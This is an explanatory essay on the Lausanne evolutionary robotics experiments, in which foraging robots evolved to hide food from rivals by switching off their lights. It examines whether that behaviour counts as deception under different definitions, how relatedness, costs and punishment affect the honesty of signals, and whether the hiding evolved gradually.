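The robots' responses to light also varied. On average they were slightly attracted to it, but 32.6% were repelled, and 36.1% were more than twice as attracted as the average.

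Most of the variation in lighting near the food was among robots that had evolved together, rather than between dark populations and bright ones. The standard deviation was 0.1 among the population averages and 0.28 among all the robots. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so differences between populations made up only about an eighth of the total variance.

The researchers attribute the variation to weak selection. When a trait barely affects a robot's score, mutations that alter it can accumulate. As evidence, they report that attraction to light varied more within populations when lights could evolve, and so carried little information, than when lights were random and carried more. The difference was significant but small, with average standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.13.

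They suggest that weak selection may also help explain why some animals, such as certain moths with many colour forms, vary so much in their signals or camouflage. The robot experiment shows only that the mechanism is possible. It did not include predators that learn which colour forms to look for, as the moths' predators do.

Mitri attributes the lower scores of robots with working lights to the same variation in responses to light. The 2.3% of robots with extreme responses scored close to zero. Among the rest, robots with a response of 0.09 did best on average, but responses from mild repulsion to moderate attraction gave much the same score, so selection had little effect within that range.

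### Incomplete suppression in other systems

Mitri suggests that the same kind of feedback may occur in animal societies where some members cheat and others police them. When policing makes cheating rare, it brings less benefit, so it declines and some cheating survives. Mitri predicts low levels of cheating and policing, with wide variation between individuals, and proposes looking for this pattern in nature.

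Animals may also fail to suppress a cue because they cannot. Mitri and colleagues give the example of a small rodent on the forest floor at night, whose rustling can reveal it to a bird of prey. Such rodents can evolve to move differently or avoid noisy ground, but they cannot move in complete silence. The robots, by contrast, could feed just as well with their lights off.

Scott, Kiers and West (2025) analysed a case of this kind mathematically in *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks*. When an insect attacks one plant, neighbouring plants connected to it by underground fungi may strengthen their defences. The attacked plant might just be leaking chemicals, which would be a cue. Its neighbours are its competitors, so it could benefit from keeping them uninformed.

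In their model, an attack reduces a plant's reproduction by d, and a plant that receives the cue can prevent this loss by spending s on defence. A warned neighbour is therefore better off by d − s. The attacked plant can suppress the cue at a cost of c. Suppression evolves when

d − s > c

For example, if an attack reduces a plant's seeds by ten and defence reduces them by two, suppression evolves as long as it reduces them by less than eight. Scott and colleagues point out that real plants release so many different chemicals when attacked that suppressing all of them may take too many resources or even be impossible.

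The reason proposed for the robots' incomplete suppression is different. Going dark carried no fitness penalty for the robots, and selection for it weakened because their rivals responded less to the lights. That could not happen in the plant model, which assumes that neighbours always respond to the cue. In a real population, a plant might leave a cue partly unsuppressed both because hiding it carries a high fitness penalty and because its neighbours have largely stopped responding.

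## Does hiding the food count as deception?

In 2007, Floreano and colleagues called the signalling of unrelated, individually selected robots "deceptive". Two years later, three of the same four researchers studied such robots more closely and wrote instead that the robots concealed, hid or suppressed information. Whether either description fits depends on how deception is defined and which part of the robots' behaviour is being described.

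### How the wording changed

Floreano and colleagues used the word "deception" for the robots' strategy as a whole and, more specifically, for lighting up far from the food. They also concluded that deceptive signalling can evolve in robots with simple neural networks. In the 2009 article by Mitri and colleagues, the word appears only in the titles of cited works.

Mitri's October 2009 thesis repeats much of the 2007 article as a chapter but drops the word "deceptive". The "deceptive signaling strategy" of unrelated robots became a signalling strategy that lowered their performance. Lighting up far from the food, previously called a "deceptive strategy" for reducing competition, was now described only as having evolved to reduce competition. In her introduction, Mitri writes that the 2007 experiment produced "what looks like a deceptive communication system", but that the robots "did not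 evolve to deceive each other". In her conclusion, she presents information suppression as an alternative to deception when interests conflict.

Journalists kept the stronger term, "deception". Headlines in MIT Technology Review and on Abrams's article described the robots as deceiving and lying. Yong (2009), in *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, reports on the article about suppression. He describes the experiment fairly accurately, with robots that become "more secretive" as their lights begin to reveal the food, but he treats secrecy and deception as the same thing. The researchers hoped to explain why animals' communicative strategies vary so much, but Yong writes of "deceptive strategies".

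### Intentions, functions and payoffs

Philosophers have traditionally defined deceiving someone as intentionally causing them to have a false belief. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, consider this too narrow even for people. A large poker bet can create enough doubt to make an opponent fold, even if it doesn't convince them that the bettor has a strong hand. The definition also excludes insects that have evolved to look misleading to predators, since an insect presumably intends nothing by its appearance.

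Biologists therefore often use a functional definition. Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, adapted theirs from Robert Mitchell's 1986 definition. Deception occurs when a receiver registers something, Y, from a signaller, the receiver's response benefits the signaller, and that response would be appropriate if Y meant X, but X is not true. Mitri mentions great tits that give false alarm calls to scare other birds away from a crowded food source. Here Y is the call and X is that a predator is present. The other birds flee, which would be appropriate if there were a predator, and the caller gets the food.

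Searcy and Nowicki added the requirement that the signaller benefit. Without it, a bird that mistook a pigeon for a hawk and gave an alarm call would count as a deceiver. They classify a false signal that doesn't benefit the signaller as an error. They define benefit as an increase in the signaller's genes in later generations. This definition also covers Marc Artiga and Cédric Paternotte's hypothetical cases, which Fallis and Lewis discuss, in which an animal harms itself but helps its relatives by misleading others.

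Other definitions emphasise what the receiver loses. In a 2010 book, the philosopher Brian Skyrms called misleading information deceptive if the sender transmits it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels* (Casey, Massey and Mishra, 2020) likewise describes a deceptive signal as one that benefits the sender and leaves the receiver with less than it expected.

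### Going dark at the food

The robots changed their behaviour most at the food, where by the end their lights were on only about 12% of the time. A robot's camera inputs measure only red and blue light, so a robot with its light off is invisible to the others except where it blocks a red glow. Since the others register nothing from it, turning the light off does not meet Searcy and Nowicki's definition of deception.

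Kopp, Korb and Mills (2018), in *Information-theoretic models of deception*, treat hiding and falsifying as two kinds of deception that work differently. They start from Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a communication channel,

C = W log₂(1 + S/N)

where W is the bandwidth, S the strength of the signal and N the strength of the noise. Hiding reduces S until the message is lost in the noise. Falsifying leaves the channel intact but replaces a true message with a false one that looks the same. A robot that goes dark at the food reduces S. A robot that lights up elsewhere could be sending a false message, since all blue lights look alike to the camera. However, Kopp and colleagues define deception as an action or intentional inaction that aims at a false belief, so the robots qualify only if one interprets "aims" very loosely.

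Biologists disagree about whether withholding a signal can be deceptive. Marc Hauser argued that silence is deceptive if the animal would typically signal in that situation and benefits from not doing so. Searcy and Nowicki think this makes little sense where nobody expects cooperation, as in fights, and they have doubts even about food calls. Suppose an animal calls whenever it finds more food than it can eat but keeps quiet about smaller finds. Others would benefit from hearing about the smaller finds, but the calls they do hear are reliable, and the silent animal has not broken the convention.

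Oddly, under Hauser's rule, staying dark at the food could count as deception while it was rare but not once it became common. In the first generations, robots lit up about half the time wherever they were, so a mutant that stayed dark at the food was withholding a common signal, and it benefited from doing so. By the last generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up at the food, so a dark robot there was no longer withholding a typical signal.

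### Lighting up elsewhere

The case for calling the remaining lights deceptive is stronger. Suppose blue light usually marks the food, and a searching robot approaches a blue light away from the food. If the robot emitting that light benefits from having one fewer rival at the food, it meets every condition of Searcy and Nowicki's definition, as the great tit does.

Two of the conditions probably held. On average, robots in most populations approached blue light, and the crowd at the food probably made the food area the bluest part of the arena. Approaching blue light was therefore a reasonable response, but it could be exploited with a light placed away from the food.

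There is much less evidence that the sender benefited. Mitri and colleagues measured selection pressure on lighting up near the food but not on lighting up elsewhere. Any benefit from lighting up elsewhere would also be less direct than the benefit of going dark while feeding, which protects the place a robot already has. A robot that lights up elsewhere isn't feeding, so it gains only if the robot it attracts would otherwise have got in its way at the food later. Since the food had room for eight of the ten robots, the attracted robot may often not have been in the way.

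Mitri and colleagues report a decrease in lighting that was greater near the food than elsewhere. This suggests that the lights elsewhere were mostly left over from the robots' randomly flashing ancestors after selection had reduced lighting near the food, and that selection had not favoured them as lures. If luring rivals away had been a large advantage, one would expect the robots to light up away from the food more often than those ancestors did. The evidence isn't conclusive, because "elsewhere" includes the area just outside the food disc. A light there could lead rivals to the food, so selection may have reduced lighting in that area while favouring it further away.

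Mitri's experiment with different levels of relatedness provides some evidence for luring. The total amount of light did not differ significantly between levels, but less related robots produced less of it near the food and more near the poison and elsewhere. However, this difference may show only that clones avoided producing light away from the food, where it could mislead their own copies.

Comparing sighted and blind unrelated robots could help test for luring, because selection cannot favour a lure that no robot sees. If the sighted robots lit up far from the food more often than the blind ones did, that would be good evidence of luring. However, Mitri breaks down lighting by location only for the sighted robots.

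Withholding can also make the other lights more misleading. Suppose five robots are at the food and five are elsewhere, and each has its light on half the time. Half of the light then comes from the food. If the robots at the food cut their lighting to 12% of the time and the others change nothing, only about a fifth of the light comes from the food. A robot that approaches a randomly chosen light will then usually go to the wrong place, even though no robot has started luring others away. Withholding alone could therefore explain why sighted robots' lights were less reliable than blind robots' lights.

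### Why the information index cannot decide

The information index measures only how predictable the food's direction is from the lights, so it doesn't show whether the lights misled the robots. Suppose the food lies in the brightest quarter of a robot's view 42% of the time, and equally often in each of the other three quarters. The index is then about 0.05. It is also about 0.05 if the food lies in the brightest quarter only 10% of the time, with the rest again split equally. Yet a robot that always headed for the brightest quarter would choose correctly 42% of the time in the first case and 10% in the second, compared with 25% if it guessed. If the brightest quarter were always directly opposite the food, the index would be 1, its maximum.

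The robots' responses provide better evidence. If the lights had mostly pointed away from the food, robots that avoided the lights would have found the food sooner, and selection should have produced avoidance. Instead, robots in nearly all populations remained slightly attracted to the lights for hundreds of generations, which suggests that the lights still pointed towards the food more often than chance.

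Searcy and Nowicki call a signal "honest on average" if receivers do better by using it than by ignoring it. In *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception* (2019), they expect signals to meet this standard once evolution has reached equilibrium. The robots' lights were close to the borderline. Robots slightly attracted to the lights had the highest average score, but it was not significantly higher than that of robots that ignored them. A signal that is honest on average can still deceive on some occasions, so some individual lights could have been deceptive even if the lights met this standard overall.

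### Did the lights leave other robots worse off?

Applying a payoff-based definition requires the robots' scores, which the researchers recorded, and a baseline to compare them with. Mitri's glossary uses two baselines. She calls a signal deceptive if it evolved because it leaves receivers worse off than individuals that do not receive it, and unreliable if it evolved because it leaves them worse off than individuals that receive a cue, such as randomly flashing lights.

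Suppose a robot scores 100 points when there are no lights and 110 when the others flash at random, because the light from the crowd then shows where the food is. If the evolved lights reduce its score to 104, it does worse than with random flashing but better than with no lights. If they reduce it to 96, it does worse than with no lights. Provided the lights evolved because of these effects, Mitri would call them unreliable at 104 and deceptive at 96.

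A robot that goes dark at the food is in effect camouflaged, and whether camouflage counts as deception depends on the baseline used. Mitri lists mimicry and camouflage as unreliable but not deceptive, while Casey and colleagues describe camouflage as a form of mimicry that typically serves to deceive.

In the 2007 experiment, working lights lowered the scores of unrelated robots, which seems to make the lights deceptive. But much of the loss came from the 2.3% of robots with extreme responses to blue light, and false signals were probably not their main problem. The range of fairly harmless responses extends about equally far on either side of the average, so the 2.3% presumably included both strongly attracted and strongly repelled robots. The attracted robots may have chased lights into empty parts of the arena, while the repelled ones would have avoided the crowd at the food because it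 still gave off some light. More honest lights would have kept the repelled robots even further from the food.

Mitri's relatedness experiment also suggests that the loss depended more on how much light the robots produced than on how misleading it was. Among the 20 populations of unrelated robots, those that produced more light scored lower, with a correlation of −0.44, while the correlation between score and signal reliability was only −0.01. However, reliability was low in all 20 populations, which would make any correlation with it hard to detect.

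The lights did lower the average score, since sighted unrelated robots also foraged worse than blind ones. A definition that requires only this harm would count the lights as deceptive. Mitri's definition also requires the lights to have evolved because of that harm, and there is little evidence that they did.

Skyrms instead compared the receiver's payoff with what it would have gained by knowing the truth. Fallis and Lewis agree with him that a deceptive signal is a misleading one that benefits its sender, but argue that his formal definition counts too many signals as deceptive. In one of their examples, a male must decide where to mate with a female who is equally likely to be terrestrial, amphibious or purely aquatic. Terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal, and aquatic females send a different one.

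When an amphibious female signals, the male's probability that she is terrestrial rises from 1/3 to 1/2. He is unsure of her type, so he takes her to the beach, which suits both. She gets 10 points, compared with 2 if he had known her type, and he gets 8 instead of 10. Skyrms's analysis counts this as deception because the signal raised the probability of something false, and she gained while he lost. Yet the signal meant that she was either terrestrial or amphibious, which was true, and it also raised his probability that she was amphibious from 1/3 to 1/2. Under a stricter test in the forum post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, a signal misleads only if it lowers the probability that the receiver gives to the true state, so hers counts as honest. The male also averages 8.7 points with the signals, compared with 6.7 without them.

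Almost any robot searching for food is worse off than it would be if it knew exactly where the food was. Under Skyrms's baseline of full knowledge, nearly all concealment would therefore count as harmful, and only the requirement of a misleading signal would keep it from counting as deception.

### What a network with 33 weights can do

The definitions give different answers for the two behaviours:

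| Definition | Going dark at the food | Lighting up elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |
| Functional (Searcy and Nowicki) | Not deceptive, since others register no signal | Deceptive if it benefits the sender, otherwise an error |
| Functional, including withholding (Hauser) | Deceptive while lighting up there is still typical | Deceptive if it benefits the sender |
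| Payoff-based (Mitri) | Suppression that makes the lights unreliable | Deceptive only if it evolved because it harmed receivers |

The intentional definition excludes both behaviours because the robots' networks have nothing that could count as an intention to cause a false belief. A network only adds up weighted inputs, and nothing in it represents what another robot has seen or is likely to do. A robot that switches off its light near food because of a large negative weight between its food sensor and its light would do the same if it were alone in the arena.

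The functional definition does not require such a representation. Fallis and Lewis explain that the sender's benefit can replace intention because both explain why a misleading signal is not an accident. A person deceives someone because they mean to, while a robot would do so because misleading lights helped earlier robots with similar weights have more offspring. This explanation concerns the history of the population, so the robot's network can be very simple. The receiver can be simple too, and Fallis and Lewis allow that one might speak of deceiving simple machines.

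Searcy and Nowicki consider mental states largely irrelevant to how signals evolve. A false alarm should have the same benefits and harms whether or not the caller has intentions and the receiver has beliefs. But they note that other researchers study animal deception to find out whether animals have these mental states. Those researchers need more evidence than an animal hiding food from its rivals, because selection can produce that behaviour in a network with 33 weights.

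## What keeps evolved signals honest?

The robots that hid the food were unrelated to their group mates, so a rival that followed a robot's light to the food was unlikely to share that robot's genes. In 2011, Mitri and colleagues tested how much this mattered by breeding robots at five levels of relatedness, from groups of unrelated robots to groups of clones, and measuring how reliable the lights became.

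### Mixing clones and unrelated robots

Each population had 100 groups of eight robots. The 160 parents of the next generation always came from the best individuals, whatever their group. At each level of relatedness, 30 populations of sighted robots and 30 of robots blind to blue light evolved for 500 generations.

The researchers set relatedness by choosing how many clones went into each group. Take a group with three copies of one genome, three of another and two of a third. A robot from either set of three has two clones among its seven possible receivers, so its signal reaches a clone with probability 2/7. For a robot from the pair, the probability is 1/7. Six of the eight robots belong to a set of three and two to the pair, so

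r = 6/8 × 2/7 + 2/8 × 1/7 = 0.25

In general, if type i makes up a share x_i of a group of n robots, Mitri calculates relatedness as

r = Σ x_i (n x_i − 1) / (n − 1)

A group of six clones and two unrelated robots has an average relatedness of 0.54, which is as close to 0.5 as a group of eight allows. Seven clones and one unrelated robot give 0.75. The robots could not direct their light at their own clones, so only the group's average relatedness should matter.

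Relatedness can favour honest light signals even though the computer compares individuals. In a group of clones, a robot whose light helps the others score extra points also helps its own genome win places among the 160 parents.

The results fit this reasoning. Across the populations, relatedness correlated with signal reliability at 0.58. More closely related robots lit up more at the food (a correlation of 0.46) and less at the poison (−0.49) and elsewhere (−0.36). They also foraged better, with a correlation of 0.64 between relatedness and score. Groups of seven clones and one outsider (relatedness 0.75) did not score significantly differently from groups made up entirely of clones (relatedness 1; p = 0.89).

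Reliability and score were even more strongly correlated (0.84), but this doesn't show that reliable lights caused all of the better foraging. Robots that forage well also gather at the food in larger numbers, which makes the lights there more informative. The blind robots provide better evidence that the lights mattered. Relatedness had no significant effect on their scores (correlation 0.12, p = 0.15), so it must have helped the sighted robots mainly through the lights they could see.

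Hamilton's rule predicts the direction of these effects. With a fixed cost and benefit, though, it predicts a switch at one level of relatedness, and reliability here changed more gradually, possibly because the cost of revealing the food varied. A sender loses nothing when its light attracts a second robot to the food, but it may lose its place when the light attracts a seventh. The researchers didn't measure these costs and benefits, so the experiment supports the rule less precisely than the food-sharing experiment by Waibel and colleagues.

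### Why the blind control matters

Among unrelated robots, lights were less reliable in sighted populations than in blind ones. In sighted populations, a robot's light could bring rivals to the food, so selection could act against revealing the food, but selection could not affect the lights of blind robots. Random mutation or a chance link between the genes for lighting and steering cannot explain the difference, because both kinds of robot had the same mutation rate and genome structure.

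The control does not fully separate changes in signaling from changes in movement. Light also affected how the sighted robots moved, and unrelated sighted robots foraged worse than blind ones. With fewer robots at the food, the lights would have been less informative even if no robot had changed when it lit up. The 2009 experiment by Mitri and colleagues largely rules out this explanation, because all its robots could see and the lights that could evolve were still less informative than the random ones. Together, the two comparisons are strong evidence that selection acted on the lights themselves.

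### Why counting signals doesn't measure honesty

Biologists often estimate a signal's reliability from its frequency, because frequency is easier to measure. This method would have failed with the robots, since the reliability of their signals rose with relatedness while the total amount of light did not vary significantly with it (a correlation of 0.1, p = 0.24).

Suppose two robots each spend half their time at the food and half searching. The first turns its light on only at the food, and the second only while searching. Both lights are on half the time, but only the first robot's light marks the food.

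Among unrelated robots, populations that produced more light foraged less successfully (a correlation of −0.49), while among clones they foraged more successfully (0.88). There was no significant relation at the three levels of relatedness in between. The high correlation among clones may reflect a difference between two honest codes. In the 2007 experiment, some clone populations lit up at the food and others at the poison, and Mitri found the poison code less efficient. The food code also produces more light, because robots spend much of a trial at the food and are rarely at the poison. If both codes also evolved in 2011, the amount of light a clone population produced would mostly depend on which code it used.

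Reliability predicted scores more consistently than simple counting did. Its correlation with scores was above 0.6 at every level of relatedness except zero, where it did not predict scores at all. The advantage over counting was statistically clear only at relatedness levels of 0.54 and 0.75.

Among animals, too, less signalling can mean more honesty in one species and less honesty in another. Mitri and colleagues point out that barn swallow chicks beg less intensely among siblings than in mixed broods, while ground squirrels give more alarm calls among relatives. Researchers take both as signs of greater honesty. A chick that begs harder gains food at its nest mates' expense, but a squirrel that calls mainly helps others.

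### Shared scores and shared knowledge

Relatives have a reason to signal honestly because they share genes and so benefit from each other's success. Unrelated partners have a similar reason when they share a score, which is why unrelated robots under group selection gained from working lights in the 2007 experiment.

Bernard and colleagues' study of signalling about remote food is a purer example. The sender and receiver had separate genomes with different numbers of genes. Their joint score depended only on how long the receiver spent at the food in the last 20 of 100 time steps, so the sender gained nothing by feeding itself. Pairs could not score above 0.2 without communication, but averaged 0.47 with it. In all 40 populations, scores rose significantly above 0.2, on average within 1.4 generations of when the sender's return to the nest began to vary with the location of the food.

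To confirm that the receivers used this timing, the researchers shifted the start of the signal. Scores fell significantly in 38 of the 40 populations. In 21, scores also fell when senders had to stay in the nest, which removed the information in the signal's duration.

In both Bernard and colleagues' study and the food-hiding experiment, communication began with an accidental cue. The robots in the food-hiding experiment competed, and selection suppressed the cue. Bernard and colleagues argue that selection turned the cue into a signal in their study, where the robots were partners. The senders in that study stayed honest without any cost or punishment, but none could have gained by misleading its receiver.

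Hiding information is also pointless if everybody already has it. Montes-Gonzalez studied pairs of simulated robots that shared a score. The robots were e-pucks, small wheeled robots common in teaching, and they searched a square arena, 1 metre on each side, for food that they could detect only by driving over it. Each robot could emit an on-or-off signal, and its partner sensed the direction it came from. When the robots also had a compass pointing to the food, they stopped signalling.

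In the single run with the compass, the best pair spent 93% of its time at the food. The three runs without a compass produced three different solutions:

| Best pair without a compass | Signalling at the food | Signalling elsewhere | Time at the food | Time at the food with signals switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal marks the food | 96.3% | 1.3% | 59% | 46% |
| No signal | 0% | 0% | 57% | 57% |
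| Signal marks the robot's position | 82.5% | 99.8% | 60% | 10% |

Montes-Gonzalez concludes that communication emerges in proportion to the value of the information it carries, but the evidence for this is thin. Signalling had no fitness penalty, so once the compass made it useless, there was no obvious selection pressure to remove it, and the signal could have drifted to being always on or always off. There was also only a single silent run with the compass, and one of the three runs without it ended in silence too.

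Signals evolved in two of three runs in the larger arena, the same number as in the small one, although the larger arena should have made information about the food more valuable. A good signal did help more in the larger arena. The pair whose signal marked the food spent 55% of its time there, compared with 39% for the pair that didn't signal and 23% for the pair whose signal only marked a robot's position. Three runs in each arena are too few to reveal anything but a very large effect of arena size on how often signalling evolves.

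The idea that information must have some value is still sound, and it applies to concealment too. If all the Lausanne robots had carried compasses, a robot's rivals would have reached the food whether or not it lit up. It would have gained nothing by turning its light off and had little reason to turn it on. Montes-Gonzalez's experiment could not test this because its robots did not compete.

### Do costs keep signals honest?

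High relatedness, a shared score and shared knowledge can all remove the incentive to conceal, although relatedness removes it completely only among clones. Punishment and other fitness penalties leave that incentive in place, and can keep signals honest only if they exceed what a cheat would gain.

The Handicap Principle, which Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975, holds that signals are honest because they are a burden to produce. A peacock's train, for example, would be a handicap that demonstrates the quality of a male that survives with it. In *The Handicap Principle*, Penn and Számadó (2019) write that this became the most widely cited explanation for reliable signals, but they consider it erroneous.

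Mitri and colleagues ran a version of the relatedness experiment in which robots lost 0.04 points for each time step their light was on. A robot feeding with its light on gained 0.96 points per step instead of 1, and one that kept its light on for a whole trial lost 48 points out of a possible 1,200. The researchers added these lost points back before analysing the scores so that they could compare foraging fairly.

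Signal reliability still rose with relatedness when producing light carried a penalty, much as it had without one. But more closely related robots now produced more light overall (a correlation of 0.48), presumably because unrelated robots had stopped producing light that did not help them. Populations that produced more light also foraged better at relatedness of 0.54 and above, with correlations over 0.69, and worse at 0 (−0.37) and 0.25 (−0.45). The penalty therefore made the amount of light a better guide to honesty without making unrelated robots honest.

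A robot lost the same number of points for a light at the food as for one elsewhere. Such a flat penalty discourages honest lights as much as misleading ones. It also gives a robot at the food a second reason to keep its light off, since doing so saves points as well as keeping rivals away. Where animals conceal something by staying silent, a larger penalty for signaling encourages concealment.

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, explain mathematically why the cost an honest signaller pays is the wrong thing to look at. Consider a chick that begs for an amount of food z. The food gives it a benefit B, and begging changes its fitness by a further amount T, so its fitness is B + T. The amount that is best for the parents to give is ẑ. The chick does best by asking for exactly ẑ if

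T = D − B′(z − ẑ) − (½B″ + ε)(z − ẑ)²

where B′ and B″ are the first and second derivatives of B at ẑ, and ε is any positive number. Higher-order terms can follow, but they don't affect the argument. D is what an honest chick gains or loses by begging.

Suppose each worm is worth 2 points to the chick, the parents do best to give four worms, and ε is 1. Then B is 2z, and the chick's fitness is

2z + D − 2(z − 4) − (z − 4)² = 8 + D − (z − 4)²

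A chick that asks for four worms gets 8 + D points, where D is the direct effect of honest begging on the chick. If it asks for five, it gets 7 + D, because the fifth worm adds 2 points but asking for it takes away 3. Asking for four is therefore better whatever the value of D. Begging can stay honest whether it harms the chick, has no effect or even helps it, as long as exaggerating loses more points than it gains.

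Számadó and colleagues mention findings that fit this conclusion. Begging calls have turned out to be less costly than biologists often assumed, and peacocks with longer trains take off faster than those with shorter ones. The paper's model identifies conditions under which honesty is stable, but it doesn't show whether a population will ever reach that state, and it doesn't rule out other stable states in which some signals are dishonest.

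The robot experiment is only a partial test of the Handicap Principle, because Zahavi's theory concerns signals about the signaller's own quality and the robots' lights gave information about the location of food. Mitri and colleagues also tested only one penalty for signalling. Their result shows that such a penalty is not enough by itself to keep signals honest. Testing the explanation that Számadó and colleagues prefer would require penalising robots more for emitting light away from the food than at the food.

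### Punishing liars

Punishment is one way to make dishonest signalers worse off than honest ones. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* (Clark and Kimbrough, 2017) was inspired by the paper wasp, whose facial markings indicate how aggressive it is. Other wasps can discover in a fight that a marking is false.

Their simulation had 3,000 agents in three castes of low, medium and high aggression. Each agent signalled a caste, and 85% initially signalled the wrong one. When two agents met, one saw the other's signal and chose to fight or to flee at a small cost. The more aggressive caste won any fight, and within a caste the richer agent won. The winner then took some of the loser's resources, and more if the loser was a liar:

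| Winner's caste | Taken from an honest loser | Taken from a dishonest loser |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 50% |
| Medium | 50% | 75% |
| High | 75% | 100% |

When an agent lost nearly everything, a new one replaced it and copied the signalling strategy of a richer member of the same caste. Winners profited from punishing liars, so the model avoids the common difficulty of explaining why anyone would punish others at a loss to themselves.

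After two million encounters, lying had disappeared from the middle caste and almost disappeared from the other two. When the researchers halved the settings, lying still disappeared from the middle caste, but about a third of the top caste continued to lie. Those liars had three to four times the resources of honest agents in their caste. At a tenth of the original settings, lying persisted in all three castes.

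Clark and Kimbrough infer that under milder punishment, populations can settle into a stable mixture of honesty and deception. Their evidence for this is less clear than they suggest. With halved settings, lying in the top caste was still declining when the runs ended. At the lowest settings, only one top-caste agent was replaced per run on average, so that caste had almost no chance to evolve, whether or not lying was advantageous. The milder versions also reduced more than the punishment, since they lowered the agents' initial resources, the resources lost by fleeing and the losses of honest agents.

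This kind of punishment would do little to stop the robots' main way of hiding food, which is to turn off their lights. Every agent in the model has to send a signal, and a fight exposes a false one. A robot that turns off its light sends no signal that could be exposed as false. Its rivals could catch it feeding only by reaching the food themselves, and by then they would no longer need its light to find the food.

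## Did the hiding evolve gradually or suddenly?

The robots of the 2009 experiment went from flashing at random to mostly hiding the food within about 50 of their 500 generations. Whether that counts as gradual depends on whether one looks at the population average, individual lineages, or the steps available to selection. The average over 20 populations can change smoothly even if every lineage changes in one jump, and a lineage can jump even where smaller steps would also have raised its score. The available steps matter most for predicting where else hiding might evolve. A behaviour can evolve quickly if each small change raises the score, but it may take a very long time if several changes are useful only together.

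### The average changed smoothly

The average information in the robots' lights peaked in generation 16 and fell until generation 46. Mitri and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.997 between generation and information over this period. A value of −1 would mean that information fell in every generation. Over 31 generations, an otherwise unbroken fall with about seven pairs of neighbouring generations in the wrong order would give −0.997.

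A rank correlation doesn't measure the size of each fall, so a single large drop in the middle could give the same value. The published curve has no such drop. It looks steep mainly because the decline took up only 6% of the 500 generations on the graph.

### Yes-or-no measures can make a smooth change look sudden

After generation 52, robots were significantly less likely to light up near the food than near the poison. This is when the difference between the two lighting rates became large enough for the test to detect, not necessarily when hiding began.

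The date when hiding seems to begin depends partly on how many populations the researchers ran. Suppose the difference between the rates grows by 1 percentage point per generation, and a test with 20 populations can detect a difference of 20 points. Hiding then seems to begin 20 generations after the rates started to diverge. With 80 populations, the averages would be twice as precise, so the test could detect a difference of about 10 points and hiding would seem to begin 10 generations earlier. Other measures of the same decline also give different dates. For example, the information index was already significantly lower than in the experiment with random lights after generation 22.

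Measures that require several things to be true at once exaggerate suddenness even more. Suppose eight robots are feeding, each with its light on for the same share of the time and independently of the others. If the food counts as hidden only when all eight lights are off, the numbers are as follows:

| Time each robot spends lit at the food | Time the food is hidden |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 40% | 1.7% |
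| 30% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 17% |
| 12% | 36% |

The fall from 50% to 40% makes complete darkness about one percentage point more common, while the smaller fall from 20% to 12% makes it 19 points more common. Someone who recorded only complete darkness would see almost no change and then a rapid rise, even if the robots had dimmed at a steady rate. Claims about abrupt changes in trained models have the same problem.

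### What averages leave out

The average across populations could fall smoothly even if every population changed suddenly. Suppose each of the 20 populations took a single generation to go from lighting up at the food half the time to never doing so, and that these switches happened at different times between generations 16 and 46. Each switch would lower the average by only 2.5 percentage points, so the curve would look like a slightly bumpy slope.

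Bernard and colleagues ran an experiment in which senders moved at a fixed speed and receivers had to evolve to use signal strength. They measured how long each of 40 populations took to do better than it could without communicating, and the times ranged from 20 to 5,000 generations. A curve averaged over all 40 doesn't show how quickly any one of them improved.

*On The Evolutionary Origin of Symbolic Communication* follows a single run with simulated robots. Communication emerged at about era 50, along with a stepwise rise in reproduction, and by era 600 reproduction had jumped to a new plateau. But the researchers took one snapshot per era, and each era lasted 100,000 time steps, so a change that took tens of thousands of steps would look instantaneous.

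No record of this kind has been published for the robots that hid the food. Mitri calculated selection pressure for each population in each generation, so she had data on each population's history. However, her thesis plots changes over time only as averages, and shows individual populations only at the end of evolution.

Even the history of one population would be an average over 1,000 robots. A mutation that switched off a robot's light at the food in one step would lower this average only as it spread. The best 200 robots produce 1,000 offspring, so a mutation can become at most about five times as common per generation. At that rate, a mutation that arose in ten robots would reach the whole population in three generations. Selection on lighting was much weaker than such a rapid spread requires, so a sudden change in a lineage would probably have looked like a slow decline in the population's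 average lighting.

### Why each small step could pay

A lineage might stop emitting light in one jump either because intermediate forms do badly or because a large mutation happened to come first. The controller's design gives good reason to think that intermediate forms did well.

A robot's light comes on when a weighted sum of its inputs is above zero. While the robot is on the food, its food sensor adds a fixed amount, equal to the sensor's weight, and its camera inputs add an amount that varies as robots move around. Suppose the inputs other than the food sensor together add between −0.5 and 0.5, with every value equally likely. The light is then on 80% of the time if the food sensor's weight is 0.3, 70% of the time if it is 0.2, and never if it is −0.5 or lower. Between 0.5 and −0.5, each small reduction in the weight means the light is on slightly less often at the food.

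A mutation changes the weight by between 0.008 and 1.0, depending on which of its eight bits flips. In the example, the smallest mutation dims the light by less than one percentage point, while the largest can switch a robot from always lit to always dark. All eight bits are equally likely to flip, so the hiding could have evolved either gradually or suddenly.

Whether a darker robot scores higher depends on how its rivals respond to light. Attraction to blue light was still rising when the information in the lights began to fall, so a robot lit 70% of the time would have drawn slightly fewer rivals than one lit 80% of the time. The gain was small because the lights of other feeding robots still attracted rivals to the same place. But the robot gained without any other robot having to change, and its foraging did not suffer, since the weights that control the light do not affect the tracks.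 So there seems to have been no fitness valley between bright and dark robots.

The final populations are consistent with this. In the last ten generations, 27.3% of the robots lit up near the food some of the time, but no more than half the time. Such robots should have been rarer if intermediate forms had done much worse than both extremes. This is weak evidence because selection on lighting had become weak by then, so poor intermediate forms would have persisted too. A better test would be to take robots from generation 16, lower the weight of the food sensor in small steps, and measure how each version scores among unmodified rivals. Mitri and colleagues report no such test.

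On the evidence there is, suppression was fast, but selection could assemble it from steps that each paid.

### Cue, response, suppression

The steps were beneficial only because they happened in a particular order. Light had to be concentrated at the food before robots benefited from approaching light, and robots had to approach light before they benefited from hiding their own. In the first generation, a robot that went dark at the food would have gained nothing, because its rivals had not yet evolved to follow lights.

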